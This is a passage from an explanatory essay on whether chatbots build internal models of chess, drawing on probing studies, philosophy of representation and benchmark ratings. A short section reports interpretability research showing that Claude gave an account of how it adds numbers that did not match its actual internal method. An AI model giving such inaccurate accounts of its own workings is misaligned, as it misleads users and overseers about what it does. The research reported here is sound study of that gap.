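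Nobody appears to have published the decisive experiment, which would be to remove a piece from an untuned chatbot's internal board, as Karvonen did with Chess-GPT, and check whether its moves change accordingly.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Studies of other games suggest that this gap matters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested language models on games with hidden information, including a simplified form of poker. The researchers used probes to read the models' estimates of hidden facts, such as how high an opponent's card was. They then pushed the activations towards a different estimate and compared the resulting actions with the models' actions when that estimate was true. The edits changed the actions only weakly. Poor probes may partly explain this, since the edits relied on directions that the probes had found.

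Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a similar gap in tic-tac-toe. They trained three small Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, by rewarding them for choosing the best move on a board described in the prompt. Before training, the models found a best move at most 8% of the time, even when software forced them to answer in the right format. After training, they found one 27% to 76% of the time.

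The training changed which features dominated the models' activations, without adding or removing information about the game. Whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed stood out, while strategic facts, such as the need to block an opponent, remained faint. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, the best model chose corresponding moves only slightly more than half the time. Nagar and Tan also showed the models boards that no legal game can reach. Probes could distinguish these perfectly from legal boards in every layer, yet the models continued to play as usual.

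The prompt described the board, so this experiment doesn't test whether the model can track a game. It does show that a general model can hold relevant information that isn't evident in its behaviour until training rewards using it. But the model must have that information in the first place. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on chess with rewards, and the models learned nothing meaningful unless the prompt listed the legal moves. Either they had no usable representation of the rules, or the training could not get them to use it.

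### How Claude adds, and how it explains adding

The clearest case of a specialised procedure inside a commercial chatbot comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, adds 36 and 59. Two internal routes work in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, as it always is when adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The network combines the two results to get 95.

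When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The network had actually used a different method.

The training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, and we would expect a model of discourse to reproduce them. It contains far fewer descriptions, if any, of Claude's procedure, which combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits, so Claude can't have learned the procedure by copying descriptions of it. More likely, the procedure developed because it helped predict the sums that appear in text. The network therefore has one mechanism for adding and another for writing about addition, and it learned both by predicting tokens.

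The adding mechanism also operates in texts that contain no visible addition. For example, the component that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation where the year of publication can be calculated from the journal's volume number. This suggests that the mechanism is not specific to arithmetic exercises, although it is still a look-up table of last digits and not a general theory of numbers.

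This separation weakens Kreinin's argument, which relies on a chatbot wrongly denying that a blending formula existed. If Claude can add without describing how it adds, a bad explanation doesn't show that the procedure is missing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that correctly explains how a knight moves may still try to move a knight that isn't on the board.

Anthropic's method traces computations through a simplified copy of the network rather than the network itself, and the researchers wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Addition is also an easier case than chess. Sums are common in ordinary text, so developers don't need to select data to teach them. Adding two numbers also takes one step, while playing chess requires carrying the result of every move forward to the next.

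## Are such sub-models only virtual, and would that matter?

Claude's adding mechanism exists inside a network that learned to predict text, and it operates when a text contains something to add. A sceptic can accept this, along with the internal boards of Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, and still deny that these networks have models of numbers or games. On this view, the mechanisms are virtual sub-models, which exist only as part of predicting what people write. If the sceptic objects only to calling them models, further probing of the activations won't answer the objection. But some versions of the objection also have testable implications for what a chatbot can do.

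### Nothing but discourse?

In *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World*, Marcello argues from ChatGPT's failures. One is the illegal chess game, and another is a story it wrote about Harold, a goose who tries to prevent the end of the world. Harold fails and the world ends, but the last paragraph says that those who heard the story will always remember his bravery. Stories about fallen heroes often end like this, and ChatGPT followed the pattern even though its story had left nobody alive. Marcello calls such outputs "hollow words" because any picture of the world behind them is borrowed.

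Marcello uses the same idea to explain why step-by-step answers are often better. Asking for them steers the network towards kinds of writing that state the relevant facts, which gives it more information to draw on. A bare list of chess moves states very few of these facts, which would explain why ChatGPT played so badly.

This has not held up as a prediction about chess. One reader commented that even a heavily fine-tuned GPT-3 probably could not finish a game of reasonable length without an illegal move. A later comment reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made about five illegal moves in 8,205, a lower rate than in ChessBenchLLM's table. Lists of moves evidently contain enough structure for a network to learn a good model of the board.

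Without relying on failures, the philosopher of science Quentin Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate text. Its makers decide what is appropriate when they select the training data and tune the chatbot. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone tries to use it to get around Brussels. Ruyant argues that people similarly misuse a chatbot when they take its output as a description of the world.

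Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that language models represent text and not the world. First, many tokens are fragments of words, and a fragment of the word "planet" doesn't stand for any part of a planet. Second, the training data are texts, not measurements. Third, the makers call these systems language models. The first reason would also imply that a digital map doesn't represent a city, since the map's individual bytes don't stand for parts of the city. The other two reasons, which concern the network's origin and purpose, may settle what its makers intended it to represent, which is Ruyant's question, but not what formed inside it during training.

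Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, take a position between the two camps. People form internal models of the world by seeing and acting, and they express parts of these models in language. A language model then learns from the language. In the paper's notation, the chain is

{zᵏ} → m → z_LM,

where zᵏ is the internal state of person k, m is the text, and z_LM is the network's internal state. A language model is therefore a model of many people's models, as far as they have put them into words. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that the network can predict the text well only if the relations among its own states mirror the relations among people's. This would explain why arithmetic on the networks' representations of words can turn "London" minus "UK" plus "France" into roughly "Paris".

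On this account, a chess sub-model would be second-hand but could still be accurate. But good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model's structure matches the domain's. The program that picks Connect-4 columns at random, for example, nearly always moves legally without representing anything about the board. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited.

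Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) give the most uncompromising version in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can read what others have written, but can also go and look. The paper represents looking as an arrow x: H → W from people's states of knowledge to states of the world. The chatbot's route goes from the prompt through the network to an output, which a person then interprets, and it contains no such arrow. According to Floridi and colleagues, the network works only within the "universe of discourse", so it learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, but not that it is.

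They extend this to systems with cameras and robot bodies, because images and sensor readings are still representations. They also consider that some internal states of a language model might track features of the world. They reply that such tracking would be parasitic, because it depends on the people who first connected the words to the world. This reply makes the argument very hard to refute by experiment, because even a perfect internal model of the chessboard would count as parasitic. For the same reason, a user can't use the argument to find out whether the chatbot is tracking the knight's position correctly.

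### Three claims in one word

Calling a chess sub-model "virtual" can mean any of these things:

- It is about chess records and not about chess.
- It operates only when the text calls for it.
- It aims at the move that people would probably play and not at the best move.

The claims about when a sub-model operates, what it is about and what it aims at are independent. A chess engine that its owner starts once a week operates only on demand, yet it is about chess and aims to win. The Maia engines, trained to predict human moves, aim at the likely move, but their input is a chess position, not text. Researchers can test directly when a sub-model operates and what it aims at. What it is about is largely a philosophical question, although experiments can rule out some answers.

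### Chess or chess records?

Philosophers who think a text-trained network could represent the world often appeal to structural correspondence. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things. A subway map corresponds structurally to a subway because neighbouring stations on the map are neighbours on the line.

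Such correspondences are too common to prove much by themselves. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) notes that the pattern of activity in a frog's neurons might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids. Williams therefore also requires that the system's processing depend on the internal relations, and that its success at some task depend on how well those relations match the things it is supposed to represent.

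It is especially hard to tell whether a model trained on text represents the world or only the text, because the statistics of text also mirror the world. Researchers found that the similarities between several language models' activations for colour words, such as "violet" and "olive", modestly matched the similarities people see between the colours. The models may represent the colours or only which colour words appear in similar sentences.

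Williams proposes an experiment to separate such explanations, using cases where the most common word pairs don't match the facts. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could edit a network's activations to match either the true capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which edit improves its performance more. Researchers have done part of this for the location of cities. When they pushed two language models' activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models became worse at naming its country. But they didn't compare this with edits based on word statistics, so the result doesn't decide between the explanations.

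Board games provide better evidence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat Othello-GPT as a prime example of a network that exploits a structural correspondence, because its success at predicting legal moves depends on its internal board. Edits that set this internal board to an impossible position provide especially strong evidence, since no game record could supply statistics about such positions.

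In chess and Othello, a pattern that fully accounts for which moves are legal differs very little from the game itself, so it hardly matters that a sceptic could still say the internal board represents only a pattern in game records. A country's capital, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people write about it. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, as Williams imagines, people might go on writing "Warsaw" for a while, and a perfect predictor of their text would be wrong about Poland. A knight's position depends only on the rules and the moves. Two people who play by post without pieces are still playing chess, and a complete list of their moves is enough to work out the position. A chess player can therefore follow the game without the experience represented by the arrow missing from Floridi and colleagues' diagram.

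Predicting game records still differs from modelling chess when the records contain mistakes. Suppose casual players often castle illegally after their king has moved and returned, and these games end up in the training data. An ideal predictor of the records would give the illegal move a probability that matches how often players make it, while an ideal model of chess would give it zero. The predictor would still benefit from an internal board, because people make this mistake only when the king and rook are on their starting squares. Williams makes a similar point about geography. To imitate someone who is bad at it, a network might start from the true capitals and then make its answers less accurate. An illegal move therefore doesn't prove that a network internally models only text.

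Ruyant applies the same analysis to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated some of the world's best Go players. Ruyant expects the same conclusion, that AlphaGo is a model of Go games that people can use to support their imagination, and not an agent playing Go. This position is coherent, but if a program can be that strong without playing Go in Ruyant's sense, then we can't infer how well a chatbot tracks the pieces or chooses moves from the claim that it doesn't represent chess.

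Another reply accepts that language models are about text but denies that this is a criticism. The essay *LLMs are world models* argues that written thought is itself a world with its own structure. Robots that collected data by pushing and lifting things would, on this view, learn everyday mechanics but nothing about quantum physics or how to end a relationship. Every model covers only part of reality, the essay argues, and text is a large and useful part. Ladyman and Nefdt lend this some support from the philosophy of science in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*. They argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language even if they don't reveal its mechanisms, just as models with the Earth at the centre could predict the planets' positions.

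This reply works against anyone who thinks a model of discourse models nothing, but it is a poor defence of a chess sub-model because it changes what counts as a mistake. If a model of text moves a knight that isn't on the board, it may be accurately predicting what a careless writer would put next, but someone who asks for a legal move wants a model of chess.

### Only when the text calls for it

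As the mixture formula showed, a general network can give chess almost no weight until a PGN header appears and most of the weight afterwards. Some sceptics take this dependence on the text as a sign that the network's chess model is temporary and therefore not real.

A sub-model can be virtual and still be usable, as virtual machines show. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as software running on another computer. A chess engine installed on one relies entirely on the host computer's chips, but it can analyse a position just as it would on a computer of its own, only more slowly. Although a simulated rainstorm produces no water, a simulated calculation produces a usable answer, and keeping track of a chess position is a calculation.

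The comparison with virtual machines shows that a sub-model can function without existing separately, but not that a chatbot's sub-model works well. Engineers design virtual machines so that programs give the same results in them as elsewhere, and they know which programs they have installed. Nobody installed a chess sub-model in a chatbot, so researchers need experiments to find out whether it exists and what it computes. It may also share parameters with the network's other abilities, and its performance can depend on the wording of the request. A chess engine on a virtual machine plays equally well however the user asks, but GPT-4o played much better when it first repeated the game's moves.

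Running only on demand is therefore harmless only if the relevant requests reliably activate the sub-model. Researchers could test this by presenting the same game as PGN, as a prose account and as a chat with jokes between the moves, and probing the network for the board each time. If they could recover the board only after PGN, the sub-model would exist but many ordinary requests would fail to activate it. If they could recover it in all three cases and the chatbot still tried to move pieces that weren't there, the problem would be how the network uses the board. The trigger need not be narrow, since Claude's addition mechanism also operates in a citation that contains no written sum.

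### Characters and the board

The dependence on context has led some writers to describe language models as simulators. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus distinguishes the network from the characters in the text it generates. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern how a situation develops but have no goals. The characters, which Janus calls simulacra, can pursue goals. On this account, a network that continues a game between Kasparov and Carlsen simulates two players who are trying to win, although training rewarded the network only for predicting text.

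Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related account in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, or more exactly as maintaining a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object for the user to guess. When the user gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because it had not settled on one at the start.

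Ruyant reaches a similar view through a different argument. Ruyant treats a conversation with a chatbot as a fiction, in which the chatbot's output helps the user imagine how such a conversation would go.

On these accounts, a network simulating a weak player should play badly even if it could play well, and the skill vector that improved Chess-GPT's play after random openings suggests that this happens. The accounts also explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct answered one joke opening with another. But naming Kasparov in the header can only call up the best approximation of his play that the network has learned.

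In twenty questions, the earlier answers leave many objects possible, so the chatbot can leave the choice open, whereas the moves of a chess game determine a single position, whether the network is simulating a grandmaster or a beginner. A network that predicts both kinds of player well can use one internal board and vary only the choice of move. Calling the players virtual is therefore natural, but the role-play accounts give no reason to think that the internal board must be vague or changeable.

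### Does imitation cap skill?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained to predict people's moves can play better than those people do. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters on PGN from Lichess, leaving out all games by players rated above 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The networks received the moves and results of the games but not the players' ratings.

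Their theory begins with a proof that imitation alone does impose a limit. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the training data, and that fᵢ gives the probability of each move by player i. A network that imitates the data perfectly plays the average of these, f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_k)/k. If R is the average quality of the moves, then

R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k))/k,

which can't exceed the quality of the best player's moves.

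The limit disappears if the network doesn't draw moves in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the network draws from its original probabilities, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most likely move. A temperature of T usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

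For example, suppose that three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a mistake, but each makes a different one. The average gives the best move 40% and each mistake 20%. The network's chance of playing the best move then depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| near 0 | almost 100% |

Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a vote among the players. Their mistakes are spread across different moves, so the best move wins even though each player usually misses it. If all three players made the same mistake 60% of the time, that mistake would win the vote, and a network at low temperature would play worse than any of them.

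The experiment agreed with the theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The first network was therefore about 500 points above the best player in its training data, giving it an expected score of about 95% against that player. Most of the improvement came from much better moves in a small share of positions, as expected if a few serious mistakes decide most games between weak players.

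The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not become stronger than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote helps only when people make different mistakes. But none of the three networks rated higher than roughly 1500, so their size and training may also have limited them.

This result refutes the simple claim that an imitator can't surpass the people it imitates. It doesn't show that imitation can take a network to any level, because voting can't correct mistakes that most players share. Nor does it show that the network plans, since a network could gain 500 points by voting without looking ahead. Millière and Buckner describe a stricter notion of a world model, as something a system can use to simulate possible futures before acting, and they know of no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its model of the board this way.

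### How reward changes the aim

Developers now train chatbots with rewards as well as by imitation. Williams argues that this changes what the network's internal states are for. Pretraining reinforces whatever makes the next word more probable, and it doesn't correct the most probable continuation when that continuation is false. In chat tuning, people compare answers and prefer those that are helpful and accurate, and training reinforces answers of that kind. Truth thus becomes one reason the network behaves as it does.

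Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière. If training selects internal states because they contribute to accurate answers, those states can acquire the function of representing the world. A network could then represent the world without cameras or a body, and adding a camera would not be enough if training never selected for accuracy. The argument contradicts Floridi and colleagues, who hold that any connection a network has to the world derives from people's.

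How much reward training changes a network's aim depends on the source of the reward. A rater who can't follow a chess game may prefer a confident explanation to a good move, and training on such ratings teaches a network to sound right. Software can check whether a move is legal and play the game to its end, and training on those results favors legal and winning moves, regardless of what people would have played. One could still call the network's output appropriate text in Ruyant's sense, but the standard of appropriateness would be success at chess.

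Reward training usually starts from a pretrained network, and developers often add a penalty for departing too far from it. If r(m) is the reward for move m and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of m ∝ old probability of m × e^(r(m)/β).

Suppose all the players share a mistake, so the pretrained network gives the best move a probability of 40% and the mistake 60%. With a reward of 1 for the best move, 0 for the mistake, and β = 0.5, the best move's weight becomes 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, against 0.6 for the mistake, so its probability rises to 83%. Reward can therefore correct a mistake that both imitation and voting would repeat. If the pretrained network had given the best move only 0.1%, the same training would have raised it to just 0.7%. A weaker penalty would allow a larger change, but a network that rarely tries a move also has little chance to learn that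 the move is good.

This may help explain why reward training improved small language models at tic-tac-toe, but improved them at chess only when the prompt listed the legal moves. Rewards can teach a network to choose good moves over popular ones, but the network must first produce enough legal moves to learn from.

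## How well do general chatbots play now, and how much depends on written reasoning?

The best chatbots that reason in writing now play chess about as well as strong club players. ChessBenchLLM's mid-November 2026 table includes the ratings below. The words in brackets are settings that control how much reasoning a model writes.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
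| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |

These ratings use the Lichess scale. ChessBenchLLM's rough conversion to the FIDE scale gives about 2130 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1760 for GPT-6 Astra and 1650 for Claude Fable 5.2.

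The intervals are wide because reasoning models are expensive to run and most have played few games. The standard error of the difference between two ratings is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, that is √(105² + 51²), or about 117 points. Carbon is 247 points ahead, so it is very probably stronger. GPT-6 Astra is only 129 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, with a standard error of 128, so Fable could easily be the stronger of the two. Some ratings are almost meaningless, such as Carbon's 2101 at the high setting, which comes from a single game that it lost.

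The high rates of legal moves are less impressive than they look, because the model can read the position in its prompt and doesn't have to work it out from the moves. Before each move, the benchmark's software gives the model the FEN and a drawing of the board in text characters, along with the moves so far and any reasoning from its previous turn. The model replies with a starting and an ending square. Tests like Carlini's, in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received only a header and a list of moves, are better evidence that a model can track the position.

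### Three ratings for one model

Other tests give very different numbers. One is Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle have chatbots play each other. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, Game Arena's first chess ranking, in August 2025, used more than 40 matches between each pair of models, which received only text and had no tools. The table compares Game Arena's rating for OpenAI's o3 with two other ratings.

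| Test | o3's rating | Scale | What o3 can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | 1686 | Estimated human rating | Text only |
| ChessBenchLLM | 1334 | Lichess | Position and earlier moves |
| *LLM Chess*, low reasoning setting | 758 | Chess.com | Position and legal moves on request |

Chance explains some of the disagreement, since ChessBenchLLM's interval for o3 runs from 1079 to 1589, but the different rating scales explain more. *LLM Chess* rates models against Dragon, an engine with adjustable skill levels. It assigns the lowest level a Chess.com rating of about 250 and adds 125 points for each further level. A rating of 758 would be very low on Lichess, but *LLM Chess* describes it as slightly above the average for Chess.com. In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player, so the models soon improved even on this scale.

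A model's score also depends on the rules of the test. In *LLM Chess*, a model can request the board, request a list of legal moves or make a move, and it never sees the earlier moves. It loses if it uses up three attempts at a valid action or takes ten turns without moving. With the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt, o4-mini's score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 73% to 97%. Replacing the drawn board with FEN raised it from 73% to 95%. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's from 73% to 87%. Each setting had only 30 games, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, but a rating depends on how well a model handles the test's format as well as how well it plays.

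Elo ratings also assume that one number can describe a player's strength against all opponents. A chatbot that plays well for 30 moves and then gives away its queen fits that assumption poorly. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third* reports that Grok 4 looked unbeatable until the semi-finals of Game Arena's August 2025 exhibition tournament, then lost its queen repeatedly in the final against o3. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had announced that the official ranking would come from games between all pairs of models, not from the knockout tournament. ChessBenchLLM's maker expects chatbots to do worse against people than their ratings imply, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

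### The same models without written reasoning

ChessBenchLLM has rated several models both with and without written reasoning. The table gives each model's best rating with reasoning, and the percentages show how many first attempts were legal moves. The Gemini figure in the second column comes from the minimal setting, which may still allow a little reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
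|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 (92.4%) | 1866 (97.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 (96.1%) | 1430 (99.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (97.5%) | 1072 (99.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 (90.1%) | 1010 (96.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 (93.1%) | 523 (98.0%) |

Most of these models gain hundreds of rating points from written reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash gains about 1,500. Without it, many chatbots are rated near or below 400, the rating of a program that plays random legal moves and so never loses a game through illegal ones. If 93% of a model's first attempts are legal and its errors are independent, it will make 40 moves without an illegal attempt in only about 5% of games. ChessBenchLLM allows a second try, but a position that caused one error may well cause another.

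Illegal moves explain only part of the weakness. In *LLM Chess*, one version of GPT-4o played 30 games against the random player without losing any through an invalid move or action. It won one, lost two and drew 27, mostly because it couldn't force checkmate within the 100-move limit. Across the benchmark, models with reasoning won 45.4% of their games against this opponent, compared with 0.7% for models without it.

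The best model without reasoning on ChessBenchLLM is still gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023. It scores about 1,000 points higher than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, probably because its training data included chess games and because it continues a text instead of holding a conversation. A network can therefore play decent chess without writing anything first, even if most chatbots don't.

The prompt may explain part of the gap here too. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a chess leaderboard with separate rankings for "continuation" and "reasoning". In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the continuation ranking with 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led the reasoning ranking with 1869. If "continuation" means continuing a game record, that format may bring out much of a modern chatbot's ability. The scores are close, but they don't cleanly compare play with and without reasoning, because Gemini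 3 Pro is a reasoning model and may have reasoned before continuing the record.

ChessBenchLLM has no ratings for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models playing without reasoning, so their high ratings with reasoning are compatible with a strong internal board, a weak one, or none.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest exception to the pattern that reasoning improves play. It has played 181 games at four reasoning settings, with ratings from 378 to 523. A tight limit on its reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since a game at the highest setting costs at least $4.20, about twelve times as much as a game by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. More reasoning doesn't reliably help other models either. Gemini 3 Flash is rated lower at high than at medium, though the difference is within the margin of error.

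In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that language models instead rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the possible moves, much as people do. The evidence is that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which led the chess ranking in February 2026, discuss piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety in their written reasoning. Chess books are full of these terms, so a chatbot that had modeled only how people write about chess would use them too, and Claude's false account of how it adds shows that a model's explanation need not match its method. Gemini 3 Flash's rating also drops at the minimal setting, which suggests that it doesn't play very well on intuition alone.

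### When the board disappears

ChessBenchLLM shows the models the position, so it can't establish whether they could follow a game without seeing the board. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested models with the board shown and with it hidden. They took positions from Lichess puzzles and played random legal moves, usually 14, to reach less familiar ones. Some questions came with a drawing of the board and were about the current position, such as whether a piece was defended. Others were about the position after a further move, such as whether a king would be in check. When the board was hidden, the models had to answer a question about captures from a long list of moves.

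The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Current position | After a further move | Board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 without | 47% | 43% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 23% | 48% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without | 28% | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning | 7% | 13% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini without | 49% | 52% | 83% |

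Most of the questions about the current position appear to need only a yes or no, so GPT-5.5's score without reasoning was hardly better than guessing would give, even though it was given the board. With reasoning, it made almost no mistakes. The comparison was uneven, because models could write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning but only 256 tokens of answer. A model without reasoning may have run out of space if it tried to work through the position in its answer.

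The hidden-board result is weaker evidence of tracking than it appears. Standard chess notation marks every capture with an x, so if the moves were in that notation, a model could answer some questions about captures by counting the marks. Claude Opus 4.6's results fit this suspicion. With reasoning, it was almost perfect when the board was hidden, but it got nearly half the questions about a further move wrong when the board was shown. Looking one move ahead from a visible board should be easier than reconstructing the whole position from a list of moves.

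*ChessQA* (2025) contains a more direct test, because some of its questions ask for the position after a series of moves. Lichess' *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* reports that GPT-5 with reasoning correctly answered 97% of questions in the category that includes these, and found the best move in 77% of short tactical puzzles. But it was right only about 40% of the time when choosing among five estimates of which side was ahead and by how much. Without reasoning, GPT-5 ranked sixth overall.

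These results also make GPT-5.5's low ChessBenchLLM rating puzzling, because a model that answers nearly every question about a board correctly should easily beat an opponent that moves at random. The rating may be low partly because judging a position requires more than knowing where the pieces are, as GPT-5's *ChessQA* results suggest. ChessBenchLLM's prompts may also suit GPT-5.5 poorly, just as the *LLM Chess* format suited o4-mini poorly.

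### Does a written board count?

A chatbot can keep track of the board in its written reasoning. Whether it then has an internal model of chess depends partly on what "internal" means, but both sides also have substantive arguments.

One argument for counting written reasoning as part of a chatbot's internal model is that it records a state, which the network updates and uses to produce later tokens. Someone who does long multiplication on paper still knows how to multiply, because the paper holds only the digits and the person supplies the procedure. Similarly, a chatbot can't write down the position after a knight move unless it has learned how a knight moves. Chess-GPT also depends on text, since it computes its board from the list of moves. Written reasoning gives a network more steps to do the same job. Ordinary users can also ask for written reasoning, but they can't ask for a board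 that only a probe can find.

On the other hand, a board that the network has just written out is easy to find in its activations, but finding it would show only that the network had read its own text, just as finding one after a FEN prompt would show only that it had read the prompt. If a chatbot can also follow the rules of an invented game from a page of instructions, its success at chess may reflect a general ability to follow written rules, with little that is specific to chess. The written board may also have no influence on the move, as when Modenbach's chatbot recommended a move that was illegal in the position it had listed.

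Researchers could test the last point by removing a piece from the position in a model's written reasoning and letting it continue, much as Karvonen removed pieces from Chess-GPT's internal board. *HalluWorld* includes a related test, in which the prompt contains a correct drawing of the board and a FEN with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate with reasoning rose from 0.3% to 4.0% overall, and from 1% to 9% on questions about a further move. The incorrect FEN evidently influenced some answers, but the model usually relied on the drawing. But both descriptions were in the prompt, and a model may treat its own writing differently.

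For someone who only wants legal moves, a correct written board that determines the choice of move is as good as one in the activations, but it is much weaker evidence about what pretraining put in the network. Keeping track of the board cannot account for the whole gain from reasoning, because reasoning still adds hundreds of points on ChessBenchLLM, which supplies the position before every move. In that test, reasoning must help mainly by letting the models read the position more carefully, try out moves and compare the results.

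### New puzzles and unfamiliar positions

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests chatbots on 100 positions that appear nowhere else. A program played six random moves for each side, then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searched for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. The program discarded most puzzles whose answer was an obvious capture. Models receive each position in FEN notation and can use up to a million tokens to find the move.

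When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. That result is now a year old. An audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude had often run out of tokens before answering. Epoch AI has since changed the test to prompt for a final move and rerun every model it could. It says the new scores are broadly similar overall to the old ones.

Five people also tried 20 of the puzzles each, without a time limit:

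| Player's rating | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% (of 19) |

The players' scores hardly follow their ratings, which is not surprising because with only 20 puzzles, a score of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Judging by the models' scores, the puzzles in the human sample were also slightly harder than the rest. The launch result suggests that in 2025 the best chatbots did about as well on them as the weaker of these players, all of whom are good by ordinary standards.

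*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on three groups of 500 positions that differed in familiarity. Positions in the first group had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. Those in the second were reached by ten random moves from each side. For the third, a program put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received each position in FEN and had to give the best move.

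At their lowest reasoning settings, the models did well only in familiar positions. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% after random moves and 51.6% with randomly placed pieces. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, but these include answers that broke the rules of chess notation, which were 14.4% of all its answers. With randomly placed pieces, even the legal moves of the three GPT models were no better than random ones.

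Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But the same rules can exclude many more moves in one position than in another. The program that placed the pieces could start the player to move in check, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. The increase in illegal moves may therefore reflect harder positions as well as unfamiliar ones. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two effects, and suggest comparing positions with equal numbers of legal moves.

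The study also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. The next table gives the average loss per move, compared with the best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. Several figures are calculated from percentages in the study.

| Positions | Minimal reasoning | Moderate reasoning | Tokens with moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | 3,400 |
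| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 11,800 |
| Randomly placed pieces | 846 | 299 | 17,000 |

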